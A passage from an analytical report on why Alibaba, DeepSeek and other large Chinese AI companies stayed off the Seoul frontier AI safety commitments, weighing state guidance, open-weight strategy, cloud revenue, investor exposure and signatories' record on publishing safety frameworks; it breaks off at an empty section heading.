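DeepSeek is the only start-up among the 17 that did not sign the Seoul commitments. If start-ups were generally willing to sign and large companies were not, DeepSeek's absence needs an explanation.

The most likely explanation for DeepSeek's absence from the Seoul commitments in May 2024 is that it was not well known. Singer was still calling the company "previously little-known" in January 2025, after its new model had attracted worldwide attention. The Seoul summit's organisers may not have thought of it eight months earlier. CAICT evidently had thought of it by December 2024, when DeepSeek signed the domestic pledge a few weeks before becoming famous.

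DeepSeek was probably the best-known Chinese AI company in the world in February 2025, when MiniMax and 01.AI joined the Seoul commitments, so obscurity can't explain why it didn't join then. But the UK government updated the list less than three weeks after the release of the model that made DeepSeek famous. A small company getting that much attention could easily have left an invitation unanswered, if it received one.

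DeepSeek's relationship with the Chinese government had also changed. Premier Li Qiang invited the company's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, to comment on a draft of the Government Work Report, the premier's annual statement of policy. Singer takes the invitation as a sign of high-level interest in the company. DeepSeek was still the size of a start-up, but its political position had become closer to that of Alibaba or Huawei. If political prominence made Chinese companies cautious about foreign pledges, DeepSeek's absence fits the pattern.

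The evidence for that reading comes from a single company, although it has the appeal of explaining both DeepSeek and the large companies. The shortage of time explains the same facts, and DeepSeek may also be less interested in pledges than its competitors. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that assesses AI companies' safety practices, still listed both DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud as non-signatories in November 2025, but no other company had joined after February either.

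### Later international pledges

Alibaba does not appear to have signed a different international pledge since the Seoul summit, though it has had few good opportunities. It might have signed one if it had objected only to something in the Seoul text, or had missed the summit by accident.

The Paris AI Action Summit of February 2025 offered companies little to sign. Its main statement was for governments and international bodies. The statement mentions the voluntary commitments launched at the earlier summits but includes no request for companies to renew them. The clearest step a company could take that week was to join the Seoul commitments, as MiniMax and 01.AI did.

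The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, also launched a tool on 7 February 2025 for AI developers to report on their safety work. MLex names OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and Google among the companies that supported it, but no Chinese company. The tool supports a code of conduct written by the G7, a group of governments that does not include China, so Chinese companies had less reason to take part.

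The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a more useful test because signatories get less paperwork and more legal certainty. The code, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, but the safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models. A developer that does not sign must still meet any obligations it has under the Act, but has to show that it complies in another way.

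The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 full signatories as of September 2026, plus xAI, which signed only the safety and security chapter. Alibaba is not on the list, nor is any other Chinese company. The Commission warns that new signatures may take time to appear, but a delay is unlikely to explain the absence of every Chinese developer more than a year after publication.

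Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI signed the Seoul commitments but not the EU code. The same is true of the four Seoul signatories from South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, and of Meta and Nvidia, which are American. The eight companies that signed both in full are all American, Canadian or French: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Alibaba's absence from the code therefore looks ordinary. Whether a developer signs may depend more on how much it expects to rely on the European market, or how it prefers to deal with European regulators, than on its attitude to safety pledges.

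The most recent opportunity to sign a pledge came in February 2026, when India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments at the AI summit in New Delhi. The Asia Group (2026), a consultancy, names 11 participants: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with the Indian developers Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket. None is Chinese. The list may be incomplete, because the consultancy introduces it with "including" and there does not seem to be a complete official list. Alibaba's absence is therefore less certain here than for the Seoul commitments or the EU code.

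These commitments were much less demanding than the Seoul ones. Companies promised to publish anonymised, aggregated findings about how people use AI by the next summit, and to improve the testing of their models across languages and cultures. They did not commit to risk thresholds or promise to withhold a dangerous model. *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), by the American think tank IAPS, calls the commitments "fairly mild from a frontier AI perspective" and a retreat from Seoul.

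Alibaba apparently did not sign the New Delhi commitments, which should have been easy for it to accept if thresholds were the only thing keeping it out of international pledges. This is only weak evidence against that explanation, because the circumstances were so unfavourable. The summit coincided with Chinese New Year, and IAPS found that China sent a smaller delegation than it had to Paris and made fewer announcements. During the same week, India joined Pax Silica, an American-led technology alliance that Fortune (2026) describes as meant to counter Chinese AI efforts. A Chinese company might have preferred not to make a promise there even if it had no objection to testing its models in more languages. Alibaba also may not have been asked to sign.

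## Evidence that state guidance shaped the choice

The state-guidance hypothesis is that large Chinese companies join safety pledges that a ministry-backed body convenes, and hold back from pledges that foreign governments convene unless Beijing signals its approval. The weak form is that Alibaba signed the AIIA commitments at least partly because an organisation close to the government asked it to. The strong form is that Alibaba stayed off the Seoul list because officials told it to, or because it saw no sign that they would approve. The weak form could easily be true without the strong one, but only the strong one would explain why Alibaba didn't sign in Seoul.

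### The government's hand in the domestic pledge

The AIIA has been close to the government from the start. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #4*, it began in 2017 under the direction of MIIT, the science ministry, the state planning commission and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet. In September 2023 the alliance announced a committee on safety and security governance, requested by CAICT, that would pass companies' views on to policymakers. Concordia AI remarked that autumn that Chinese companies had so far preferred general statements on AI ethics, and that the AIIA could become a venue for shared commitments, which it did about a year later.

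Alibaba also had a practical reason to take an AIIA invitation seriously, because the alliance's self-discipline pledge of 2019–2020 had contributed to binding rules. According to Singer, CAICT officials led the working groups behind the pledge. Rules on recommendation algorithms (which choose what an app shows each user) took effect in March 2022, and rules on deepfakes (realistic AI-generated images, video or sound) in January 2023. The recommendation rules directly affected Alibaba because its shopping apps rely on such algorithms. Companies in the working groups would have had a rough idea of the rules two or three years early, and might have been able to influence them.

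Singer does not say which companies joined the earlier pledge or whether they benefited from it. The same experts may have advised on both the pledge and the rules, in which case a company that ignored the pledge would have lost little. But for an Alibaba executive deciding in December 2024, a reasonable chance that the new pledge would turn into regulation would have been enough reason to sign, because signing required little of the company.

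China's leadership had also made its position on AI safety clearer by then. In July 2024, two months after the Seoul summit, the Communist Party's Central Committee called for "instituting oversight systems to ensure the safety of AI", and classed AI safety with cybersecurity and natural disasters as a matter of national and public security. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025) describes this as making AI safety oversight a national priority. When CAICT collected signatures in December 2024, companies knew that AI safety had the leadership's attention.

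Some signatories probably cared more about who sponsored the commitments than about what they said. For example, the state-owned phone company China Mobile and China Telecom's AI subsidiary both signed, though neither was a leading developer of frontier models.

Still, the pledge does not seem to have been compulsory, since CAICT is not a regulator and companies could apparently decline its invitation. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, the chief executives of four start-ups, Baichuan, Moonshot AI, ModelBest and Zhipu AI, spoke about AI safety, and Baichuan's likened the extinction risk from artificial general intelligence to that from nuclear bombs. Of the four companies, only Zhipu was among the first 17 signatories of the AIIA commitments, although the other three companies' leaders evidently took the subject seriously or wanted to appear to.

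### Launching a domestic version first

The government may also have wanted its own pledge because China has a habit of launching a domestic version first, which Singer illustrates with the Global AI Governance Initiative and Bletchley. President Xi Jinping announced the Initiative on 18 October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. It endorses human control over AI and risk-based testing, and also calls for respect for national sovereignty and discussion of a new international institution within the United Nations. Wu Zhaohui, the vice minister of science and technology, represented China at Bletchley and referred to the Initiative in his speech. He could present China as bringing its own ideas to the summit and not just accepting Britain's.

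The same sequence may have helped MiniMax and 01.AI, which signed the AIIA commitments before the Seoul ones. But it fits the other companies badly. Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments before any AIIA safety pledge existed, and Alibaba and the other large companies signed the AIIA commitments but not the Seoul ones.

The pattern therefore gives little support to the strong form. If a domestic version makes an international commitment politically easier, Alibaba should have found it easier to sign the Seoul commitments after December 2024 than before. It still has not signed, which suggests either that the domestic pledge was not enough to remove the political obstacles for a large company, or that politics was not what had held Alibaba back. One example from diplomacy is also a weak basis for predicting what companies will do, because governments need a text they can defend at home, while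 a company mostly needs to know that signing won't get it into trouble.

### The approach to Chinese companies

The most direct evidence about what happened before Seoul is still Singer's report that the organisers approached Chinese companies once they realised how important it was to include companies from the world's second AI power. This rules out the possibility that the organisers ignored China and Zhipu volunteered. But Singer does not report how the companies responded, or whether any of them consulted the government first.

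Those details would largely settle the matter. If Alibaba asked officials and they refused, the strong form of the claim would be right. If it declined to sign without asking anyone, business reasons or its own caution would be the more likely explanation.

The organisers probably had Alibaba in mind. The UK government's list of confirmed attendees for Bletchley, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), includes Alibaba and Tencent, so British officials had dealt with Alibaba only six months earlier. Singer's wording also suggests that the approach came fairly late, which would have suited a start-up better than a company with several layers of lawyers and government-relations staff. A late approach could explain why Alibaba did not sign in May 2024, even if Beijing gave no instruction. It would not explain why Alibaba still had not signed the following February, after nine months to consider the text.

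### What the Chinese government did at Seoul

The Chinese government took part in the Seoul summit but signed neither of its main statements. The two omissions had different causes.

The Seoul Declaration came from an online leaders' session on 21 May 2024 to which the hosts had not invited China, so China's absence from the Declaration was not a refusal. According to Asia Business Daily's *Presidential Office*, a South Korean official said that the hosts had discussed invitations mainly among those who attended the previous year's session at Bletchley. *The AI Seoul Summit*, an analysis by the American think tank CSIS, likewise found that Seoul followed the Bletchley invitation list, with China attending only the ministers' meeting.

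The ministers' meeting on 22 May is stronger evidence. China attended in person, with representatives from government, academia and "top companies", according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. At the meeting, 27 countries and the EU signed a statement agreeing to work on shared risk thresholds for frontier AI, such as for models that could help someone acquire chemical or biological weapons. China did not sign it. The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), the official list of participants, names 20 governments, and the other 19 all signed. Eight countries not on that list also signed, so the hosts do not seem to have been strict about who could add their name, and China could probably have signed but chose not to.

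The best evidence for the strong form is that China's government did not endorse a statement on risk thresholds, the central idea of the Seoul commitments, at the same summit where none of China's large technology companies signed the commitments. A politically careful company would also have noticed that the hosts were announcing the company commitments on the same day as a leaders' session that excluded China's government.

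However, the timing weakens the connection. The companies' list came out on 21 May, a day before the ministers' statement, so Alibaba could not have been following a public decision. It might have privately known what officials planned, but there is no evidence that it did. Zhipu also faced the same conditions and signed the commitments.

China's signatures on the Bletchley and Paris statements don't suggest a general objection to summits hosted abroad. China sent a vice minister to Bletchley but a vice premier to Paris, as Xi's special representative, which Concordia AI considers a significant step up. Singer and colleagues see the launch of CnAISDA beside the Paris summit as a sign that China was willing to discuss frontier AI outside the United Nations, the forum it usually prefers. If Alibaba had been waiting for Beijing to view the summits more favorably, February 2025 was about the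 best moment it was likely to get, but it still did not sign the Seoul commitments.

Tencent was the only large Chinese technology company on the Seoul summit's participants' list, and it attended without signing the commitments. Of the 17 companies listed, 14 signed. The other two that did not were South Korean, LG AI Research and SK Telecom. South Korea's government was co-hosting the summit and promoting the commitments, so these two companies presumably had reasons other than state guidance for not signing. Tencent may have had such reasons too, so its decision does not by itself show that state guidance was the cause.

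### Alibaba in bodies that China convenes

Alibaba has been much more involved in AI governance when Chinese institutions are in charge. The clearest case is the World Internet Conference (WIC), a Beijing-based organisation that holds a large annual meeting in Wuzhen. Alibaba was one of the six organisations that initiated the WIC in its present form in 2022, and the WIC's chair in 2024, Zhuang Rongwen, also headed the CAC. When the WIC set up an AI committee of more than 170 members in November 2024, it elected Wang Jian, the founder of Alibaba Cloud, as chief chairman (China Daily, 2024). Wang still held the post a year later (China Daily, 2025).

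Wang's position does not make Alibaba the head of the committee. China Daily also introduces Wang as a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering and the head of a research laboratory, and does not describe the appointment as a seat for Alibaba. But the company does contribute in its own name. Two Alibaba Cloud employees, along with people from CAICT, Tencent and MiniMax, are among the experts and contributors to a WIC report on global AI governance by Zeng, Wang (a different Wang) and colleagues.

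Alibaba has a more technical role at MIIT. In late 2024 the ministry set up a 41-member committee to write AI standards, including for testing and large language models. One member is Judy Zhu Hongru, who oversees standards work at Alibaba's cloud unit, according to Feng's *Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent execs among Big Tech members* in the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns. Executives from Baidu, Tencent and Huawei also have seats. The committee has a working group on safety and governance, and by March 2025 it had drafted a plan to complete a series of safety standards within two to three years. These standards could affect Alibaba's products directly, so it has good reason to want a say in them.

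| Date | Event or body | Convener | Alibaba's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley summit | British government | Attended |
| May 2024 | Seoul summit and commitments | British and South Korean governments | Not on the participants' list; did not sign |
| November 2024 | AI committee of the WIC | Organisation chaired by the head of the CAC | Founder of Alibaba Cloud elected chief chairman |
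| Late 2024 | AI standards committee | MIIT | An executive is a member |
| December 2024 | AIIA commitments | AIIA and CAICT | Signed |

The last three entries fall within about six weeks of each other. They make the weak form convincing because the AIIA pledge was one of several state-sponsored AI governance projects that Alibaba or people close to it joined that winter. It would have been odd for the company to help MIIT write safety standards but refuse a safety pledge from MIIT's think tank.

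They don't show that Alibaba avoids foreign-led work on principle. A company naturally takes part most in the country where it has its headquarters and most of its customers, and Alibaba did attend the Bletchley summit. In the WIC report, Zeng and colleagues want a global system centred on the United Nations, but they include the Seoul commitments among the summit outcomes that have helped to build a global consensus. They also discuss the AIIA pledge alongside the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. If officials had wanted Chinese companies to avoid the Seoul commitments, a conference so close to the internet regulator would have been unlikely to publish a report praising them.

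The Chinese government has also been building its own international venues. One is the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where CAICT released the 2025 Framework. Concordia AI notes that Premier Li Qiang opened the conference that year. Another is the World AI Cooperation Organization of July 2026, which grew out of a Chinese proposal made a year earlier. It came too late to have affected Alibaba's decisions about Seoul, but it may someday ask companies for safety commitments. If Alibaba signed a demanding international pledge with a Chinese sponsor, that would suggest the convener had been the problem in Seoul, whereas if it declined, the content of the Seoul commitments would be a likelier explanation.

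### The regulator as the main audience

Alibaba must satisfy the CAC before it can offer a chatbot to the Chinese public, regardless of its voluntary commitments. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require developers to register public chatbots and image generators, in a process that Concordia AI compares to licensing. The developer tests its model against a bank of questions on the risks that concern the authorities, and gives regulators access to the model before launch so they can check the results. The CAC's provincial and national offices must both approve. By the end of 2024, they had registered 302 systems, 238 of them that year.

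A draft standard from October 2023 would have required developers to manually check 4,000 items of training data, at least 96 percent of which had to be acceptable, and to ask the model 1,000 test questions, with a pass rate of at least 90 percent. It listed 31 kinds of risk, including content that violates "socialist core values", discrimination and breaches of commercial rules. It did not focus on the severe risks that the Seoul commitments address.

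Alibaba therefore has most reason to satisfy the Chinese state on AI safety. A failed registration would keep a product off the Chinese market, while staying off the Seoul list has no comparable penalty. This favours the weak form, since it gives Alibaba strong reason to agree when a ministry's think tank asks it to sign. It favours the strong form only if officials disliked the Seoul commitments, and the registration rules provide no evidence that they did.

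### The start-ups that signed

Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI signed the Seoul commitments under the same government, which is evidence against the strong form of the claim that state guidance shaped Alibaba's choice. The registration rules apply to start-ups as well as to Alibaba. If anything, a start-up with one main chatbot is more vulnerable to a regulator's disapproval than Alibaba, which has income from shopping and cloud services while it waits for approval.

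Nobody has published an instruction to stay away from the Seoul commitments. That alone proves little, because Chinese officials can make their wishes known privately. But if they had disapproved, the Chinese signatories would probably have kept quiet about signing. Instead, Zhipu's chief executive drew attention to the company's participation in June 2024, a few weeks after the summit, at a Beijing conference organised by the Beijing Academy of AI, a state-backed laboratory.

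Signing did not visibly hurt the start-ups. Seven months after Zhipu signed, the AIIA accepted it as one of the first signatories of the AIIA's own pledge. MiniMax contributed to the WIC report after joining the Seoul list. Two more Chinese companies joined the list in February 2025, which would be strange if Zhipu's signature had caused trouble with the authorities, since people in such a small industry would presumably have heard about it.

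### Whether large platforms are watched more closely

A defender of the strong form could reply that Beijing tolerates things from start-ups that it would not accept from Alibaba. This is plausible given the company's history. In November 2020 regulators halted the stock market listing of its affiliate Ant Group, and in April 2021 they fined Alibaba a record 18.2 billion yuan for abusing its market power. After that, executives would think carefully before making even a harmless promise to foreign governments. A large platform's signature would also look more like a Chinese position than a start-up's would.

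The reply accounts for the absence of all the large companies. It can also explain DeepSeek's absence, since DeepSeek was attracting the attention of China's leaders by the time MiniMax and 01.AI joined. But it was easy to construct after seeing who had signed, so it needs independent evidence. If close attention from Beijing made large companies avoid foreign-led AI safety projects, they should have been reluctant to attend the summits as well, but Alibaba and Tencent both went to Bletchley, and Tencent went to Seoul. Attending a meeting is less risky than signing a document, but defending the claim on that basis limits it to signatures, which are what it is supposed to explain.

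Alibaba may also have been cautious without officials discouraging it. Remembering the fine, the company might have decided not to sign without asking anyone, because being refused permission would be awkward and getting it would bring little benefit. To outsiders, this would look the same as following an instruction. But the decision would not have been the government's, and casual encouragement from an official might have changed it.

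State sponsorship very probably helped to bring Alibaba into the AIIA commitments, though it must also have helped that signing required little of the company. State guidance did not keep Chinese companies in general out of the Seoul commitments, since three signed, at least one advertised it in Beijing, and none seems to have suffered for it. Alibaba may still have wanted a clearer sign of official approval than a start-up would need, even if nobody told it to stay out. That would fit its history, but so would the simpler explanation that it saw little to gain from signing.

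## Evidence that business interests shaped the choice

Alibaba may have stayed out of the Seoul commitments for business reasons, because signing would have had more drawbacks and fewer benefits for it than for a start-up. Its strategy of letting anyone download strong models is hard to reconcile with a promise to withhold dangerous ones. Alibaba also has shareholders in New York and cloud customers abroad who could hold it to a published promise. Signing would have gained it a place on a British government list, which would help a famous company less than an unknown one.

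The evidence that business interests shaped Alibaba's choice is circumstantial. It shows what Alibaba and similar companies did, but companies can do the same thing for different reasons. The best available check is a comparison with companies that faced similar costs and signed anyway.

### Open weights and the cloud business

A developer can't recall open weights or enforce its safeguards on them, so a Seoul signatory has to be confident before releasing them that the model will stay below the company's thresholds.

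Alibaba probably has more at stake in open releases than any of its competitors. Its Qwen models lead in downloads, and developers have published 151,448 models derived from them on Hugging Face, compared with 82,506 derived from Google's models, according to 陈.

Alibaba's open Qwen models are free to download, and until recently the company earned money from them mostly through its cloud business. Developers pay to host a Qwen model on Alibaba Cloud but usually pay no fees to run one in their own data centre, according to 凤凰网's *开源AI“免费午餐”结束？* (2026). The open models therefore serve partly as advertising for the cloud business. AI products brought in 17.92 billion yuan ($2.67 billion) in the September 2026 quarter, according to Global Times' *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips* (2026). Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, said on the earnings call that this was 49 percent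 of the cloud unit's recurring revenue from outside customers, according to 中财网's transcript.

Alibaba does not appear to have published how much of that money comes from people who first downloaded Qwen. 饶 attributes the growth to AI laboratories that train and run models, and to customers in industries such as cars, finance and biotechnology. Some of them may rent Alibaba's chips without using Qwen. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025), a study of Chinese open-weight models, concluded that it was uncertain whether commercial strategies based on such models would be viable in the long term.

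The sums were also much smaller when Alibaba first had the chance to sign. Revenue from AI products has more than doubled year on year for 13 quarters in a row, so it was at most about 4.5 billion yuan in the September 2024 quarter, assuming Alibaba counted the same products then. But the rapid growth began in 2023, so Alibaba already had reason to protect this business.

Alibaba usually keeps its most capable models closed, which is a more serious problem for the open-weights explanation. It sells these models under the name Max. The first with downloadable weights was Qwen3.8-Max in August 2026, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*. The previous Max model was closed, as *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* notes.

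| Model | Launch | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Max | January 2025 | Closed |
| Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | Closed |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 2026 | Closed |
| Qwen3.8-Max | August 2026 | Open, but only for text |
| Qwen4-Max | November 2026 | Closed |

On a strict reading, if the Seoul definition of frontier AI covered any Alibaba model in February 2025, it was Qwen2.5-Max, and most of the company's open models fell outside it. Alibaba could have set risk thresholds for Qwen2.5-Max, its closed flagship, and kept releasing its other models.

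Alibaba's lawyers might still have worried that critics would reject such a narrow reading. Because the open Qwen 2.5 models were so strong, the company would have had to argue in public that they weren't frontier models.

### Companies with similar costs that signed

Meta signed the Seoul commitments while it was releasing the weights of its Llama models. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission on China, points out that Llama's licence had some restrictions. Even so, anyone with the weights could remove the safeguards. But Meta, unlike Alibaba, had no large cloud business, so it would not have lost cloud customers by withholding a Llama model.

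Google, which signed the Seoul commitments, is a closer match for Alibaba. It rents out cloud computing, keeps its flagship models closed and releases smaller ones with open weights, which is roughly what Alibaba usually does.

The comparison isn't perfect, because Google and Meta had both made similar promises to the White House in July 2023. Signing in Seoul therefore added fewer commitments for them than it would have for Alibaba, which had made no such promises to anyone.

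The Chinese signatories had made none either. Luong lists Zhipu AI and MiniMax among the top Chinese developers of open models, and both have continued to release strong ones since signing. Their experience suggests that the promise places little burden on developers in practice, at least until a model approaches a threshold.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that four Seoul signatories, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, have weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if they approached their red lines. Alibaba couldn't have known this in 2024, but it could have seen that the promise was not permanent, because the Seoul text already allowed signatories to change their approach if they explained why.

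### Why Alibaba closed Qwen4-Max

Alibaba kept the weights of Qwen4-Max closed when it launched the model in November 2026, three months after releasing the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, and does not appear to have given a reason. The launch post did not mention releasing the Max weights, according to 박 (2026), in *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델*, a summary on a Korean developers' forum. The post described Max as the first of the Qwen4 models and promised that smaller ones would be open. Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026) and Deutscher (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with training, attention optimizations*, also mention the smaller models but give no reason for closing the largest. Three days after the launch, Wu praised the model in prepared remarks to investors but did not mention the weights.

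Money is the most likely reason for Alibaba's choice. In August, Reuters reported that Alibaba planned to take a share of the revenue that major users earned from Qwen3.8-Max. In its account of the report, 凤凰网 (ifeng.com) compares the plan with the licence for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Companies that make more than $20 million a year by selling K3 as a service must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot, which can take up to 30 percent. Alibaba had not yet settled its own percentage, but it evidently wanted more revenue from open models than cloud hosting was bringing in.

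Because Qwen4-Max's weights are closed, every customer has to go through Alibaba's own services, where developers pay $1.50 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) of input and $4.50 per million of output, as Stan reports. The model has 2.4 trillion parameters, far too many for an ordinary computer, so open weights would probably have mainly benefited companies with their own data centres, including cloud providers that compete with Alibaba.

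Alibaba also needed the income. It invested 50.5 billion yuan in the September quarter, 60 percent more than a year earlier, and its free cash flow (the cash left after investment) was minus 34.5 billion yuan, according to 饶. Wu did not expect positive cash flow until the second half of 2028. The segment that includes the Qwen laboratory lost three times as much as a year earlier, partly because the Qwen app had become more expensive to run.

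Safety may also have played some part, but the evidence for that is weaker. Alibaba apparently didn't present the closed weights as a precaution when it launched Qwen4-Max, even though it promoted the model's safety training at the launch. The closed weights are also weak evidence of any new concern about misuse, because Alibaba was returning to its usual practice. Stan contrasts Qwen4-Max with earlier Qwen flagships, but of the earlier Max models, only the most recent had open weights.

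Whatever the motive, keeping Qwen4-Max closed removes one drawback of signing the Seoul commitments, because Alibaba can still add safeguards to the model or withdraw it. The smaller Qwen4 models will still be open, though most may not meet the Seoul definition of frontier AI.

But Alibaba's flagship model was also closed for most of the time since the Seoul summit. It was closed when MiniMax and 01.AI signed in February 2025 and for another 18 months after that, yet Alibaba did not sign. Open weights may have added to its reluctance, but they are unlikely to have been the main reason.

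### Whether Alibaba had the staff to write a framework

Signing would also have committed Alibaba to writing a safety framework by early 2025. To write a credible one, it would have needed people who could test models for biological and cyber risks, and managers with the authority to stop a launch. If it had few such people, the deadline might have deterred it from signing.

Job advertisements could in principle show whether Alibaba was hiring people to work on safety. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026), published in June by three researchers at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, compares vacancies at Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI in eight areas, including coding, robotics, voice and AI for science. Alibaba is hiring in all eight, with one vacancy for work on a voice assistant for cars. Safety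 isn't one of the areas, and the results include nothing about safety hiring at Alibaba.

This doesn't show that Alibaba has no safety staff or isn't recruiting any. The researchers were studying commercial and technical strategy, and the lack of a safety category applies equally to the other five companies. Vacancies are also weak evidence of who already works at a company, and these were collected in June 2026, so they are a poor guide to 2024. The Future of Life Institute credits both the Qwen team and Alibaba's security team with safety work, although it also found that Alibaba had not published a safety framework.

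A staff shortage is unlikely to explain Alibaba's choice, because Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI signed the Seoul commitments with far fewer resources. Zhipu hadn't published a safety framework by mid-2026 either, so a company could evidently sign without being ready to write one.

### Exposure to investors and to Washington

Alibaba's shares trade in New York and Hong Kong, and investors pay attention to its models. When it released Qwen3.8-Max, the shares rose 4.5 percent in early New York trading and 7 percent in Hong Kong, according to *Alibaba Unveils Its Largest AI Model Yet As China Closes The Gap* (2026). American shareholders can sue a listed company over misleading public statements. A framework with specific thresholds would give them more to cite in a lawsuit than the AIIA commitments do, because it would be hard to prove that a company had broken a "realistic" baseline it never published.

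However, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia also have shares traded in the United States, and they all signed the Seoul commitments. Their lawyers must have considered the same risk from investors and found it acceptable. If that risk deterred Alibaba, being a Chinese company must have made it worse.

American suspicion of Chinese technology companies is the most obvious business concern that could have influenced Alibaba, but it could have pushed the company either toward or away from signing the Seoul commitments. The Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that leading Chinese AI companies face US allegations of military ties, which Alibaba Cloud and Zhipu both deny. Alibaba might have expected hostile officials and journalists to scrutinize its safety framework and treat any lapse as proof of bad faith. Or it might have decided that it needed a respectable foreign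 pledge more than its competitors did. The report doesn't establish how much the allegations worried Alibaba two years earlier.

Zhipu's experience is more informative because the dates are clear. On 16 January 2025, eight months after Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments, the US Commerce Department put it on the Entity List, which restricts what American companies may sell to it. Signing had evidently not protected Zhipu from US restrictions. Anyone at Alibaba who was considering the commitments that winter would have had reason to doubt that signing would help with the company's most important foreign critics. But MiniMax and 01.AI could see this too, and they signed three weeks after Zhipu was listed.

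### What recognition was worth

MiniMax clearly stood to benefit from recognition abroad. Wu and colleagues report that it earned 73 percent of its 2025 revenue outside China. In June 2026 it was advertising 16 jobs in San Francisco and others in London, Berlin and Tokyo.

Zhipu fits this explanation less well, although it signed first. Only 9.8 percent of its 2025 revenue came from abroad, and its job advertisements name Chinese government institutions and state-owned companies as target customers. Some of the advertisements also mention large US companies, so Zhipu may have hoped for more foreign business than it got. It may also have wanted to impress investors, or Chinese customers who would notice that it was the only Chinese company on the list. The revenue figures aren't enough to determine which of these motives it had, and both companies earned their 2025 revenue after they had signed.

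Alibaba had less use for the list on each count. When Wu described demand for its cloud services in November 2026, the customers he mentioned other than AI laboratories were Chinese, including large state-owned companies and businesses in manufacturing, cars and biotechnology. A British list would do little to attract them. Alibaba also didn't need the list to attract investors, who bought HK$80 billion of new shares that August to fund its AI plans.

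Alibaba could still have benefited from some goodwill abroad, where it is well known but lacks trust. But a voluntary pledge to test its own models would not have answered American officials' questions about the Chinese military.

The most convincing part of the business hypothesis is that Alibaba had little to gain from the recognition that signing would bring. This argument also applies to Tencent and Baidu, which were already well known and did most of their business in China. It holds even if the Seoul commitments were easy to keep, because without a clear benefit, nobody at Alibaba would have had much reason to seek the internal approvals that a public promise requires.

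## What signing has brought other companies

The best test of the weak-incentives hypothesis is whether the companies that signed the Seoul commitments benefited from it. If signing had won them customers, trust or gentler treatment by foreign governments, not signing would have put Alibaba at a disadvantage.

Most of this record dates from after February 2025, so it isn't evidence of what Alibaba expected when it had the chance to sign, but it can help show whether expecting little from signing would have been right.

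### Who has kept the Seoul commitments

The UK government's text names no body to monitor the commitments, sets no penalty for breaking them and has no procedure for removing a company from the list. Each signatory reports on itself. Each signatory's safety framework was due by the Paris summit in February 2025, but missing that deadline had no visible consequence. All 20 signatories were still on the list in June 2026.

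The deadline was easy for some companies. Anthropic and OpenAI had published frameworks in 2023, and Google DeepMind published one days before the Seoul summit, so all three were promising something they already did. Meta published its first framework a week before the Paris summit. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), xAI reported having one by July 2025.

According to the Future of Life Institute, these five companies all had frameworks by June 2026, while two other signatories it assesses, Zhipu and the French developer Mistral AI, had none. The record for the remaining 13 signatories is less complete. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* covered twelve developers in 2025, so if all of them were signatories, about 60 percent of signatories had published a framework by then.

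Lax enforcement made a signature less valuable, but it also made signing less of a burden. Alibaba could apparently have signed, published nothing and stayed on the list. Weak incentives can therefore explain why Alibaba would neglect to sign, but they don't explain well why it would refuse if asked directly.

### Zhipu's missing framework

Two sources disagree about whether Zhipu kept its promise. Elmgren and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments. A month later, the Future of Life Institute listed Zhipu's framework as published and its implementation as in progress.

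Elmgren and colleagues were right. The other entry probably came from Zhipu itself, which had picked that answer from a list of options in the July 2025 survey without linking to a document. No such framework seems to be publicly available. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute advised Zhipu to "publicize the full safety framework", which suggests that it had not been published. In the survey for the July 2026 index, Zhipu instead chose "No official Safety Framework published (yet)."

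Zhipu may have ticked the wrong box in the 2025 survey, or it may have meant an internal document. It has no public framework, but its other answers give some idea of what one might contain. Zhipu said it could return a model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours and had a written emergency plan with a named incident commander. It also reported training a model specifically on dangerous tasks, including in biology, chemistry and cyberattacks, to see how much harm the model could do.

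Zhipu also said it had a written policy of telling regulators if a model exceeded its threshold for unacceptable risk. OpenAI and xAI said they had no such policy. If Zhipu's answers are accurate, the company does some of what a Seoul framework would describe. But outsiders can't read the threshold, so they can't check whether a model exceeds it, and the Future of Life Institute acknowledges it can't independently verify what companies report.

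There is much less evidence about MiniMax and 01.AI. Elmgren and colleagues' statement covers both without naming them, and the Future of Life Institute's index assesses neither. The two companies joined three days before the Paris summit, so they could hardly have met the original deadline, but they had eight months before Elmgren and colleagues wrote. Neither appears to have published a framework since.

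### What the signature did for Zhipu in Washington

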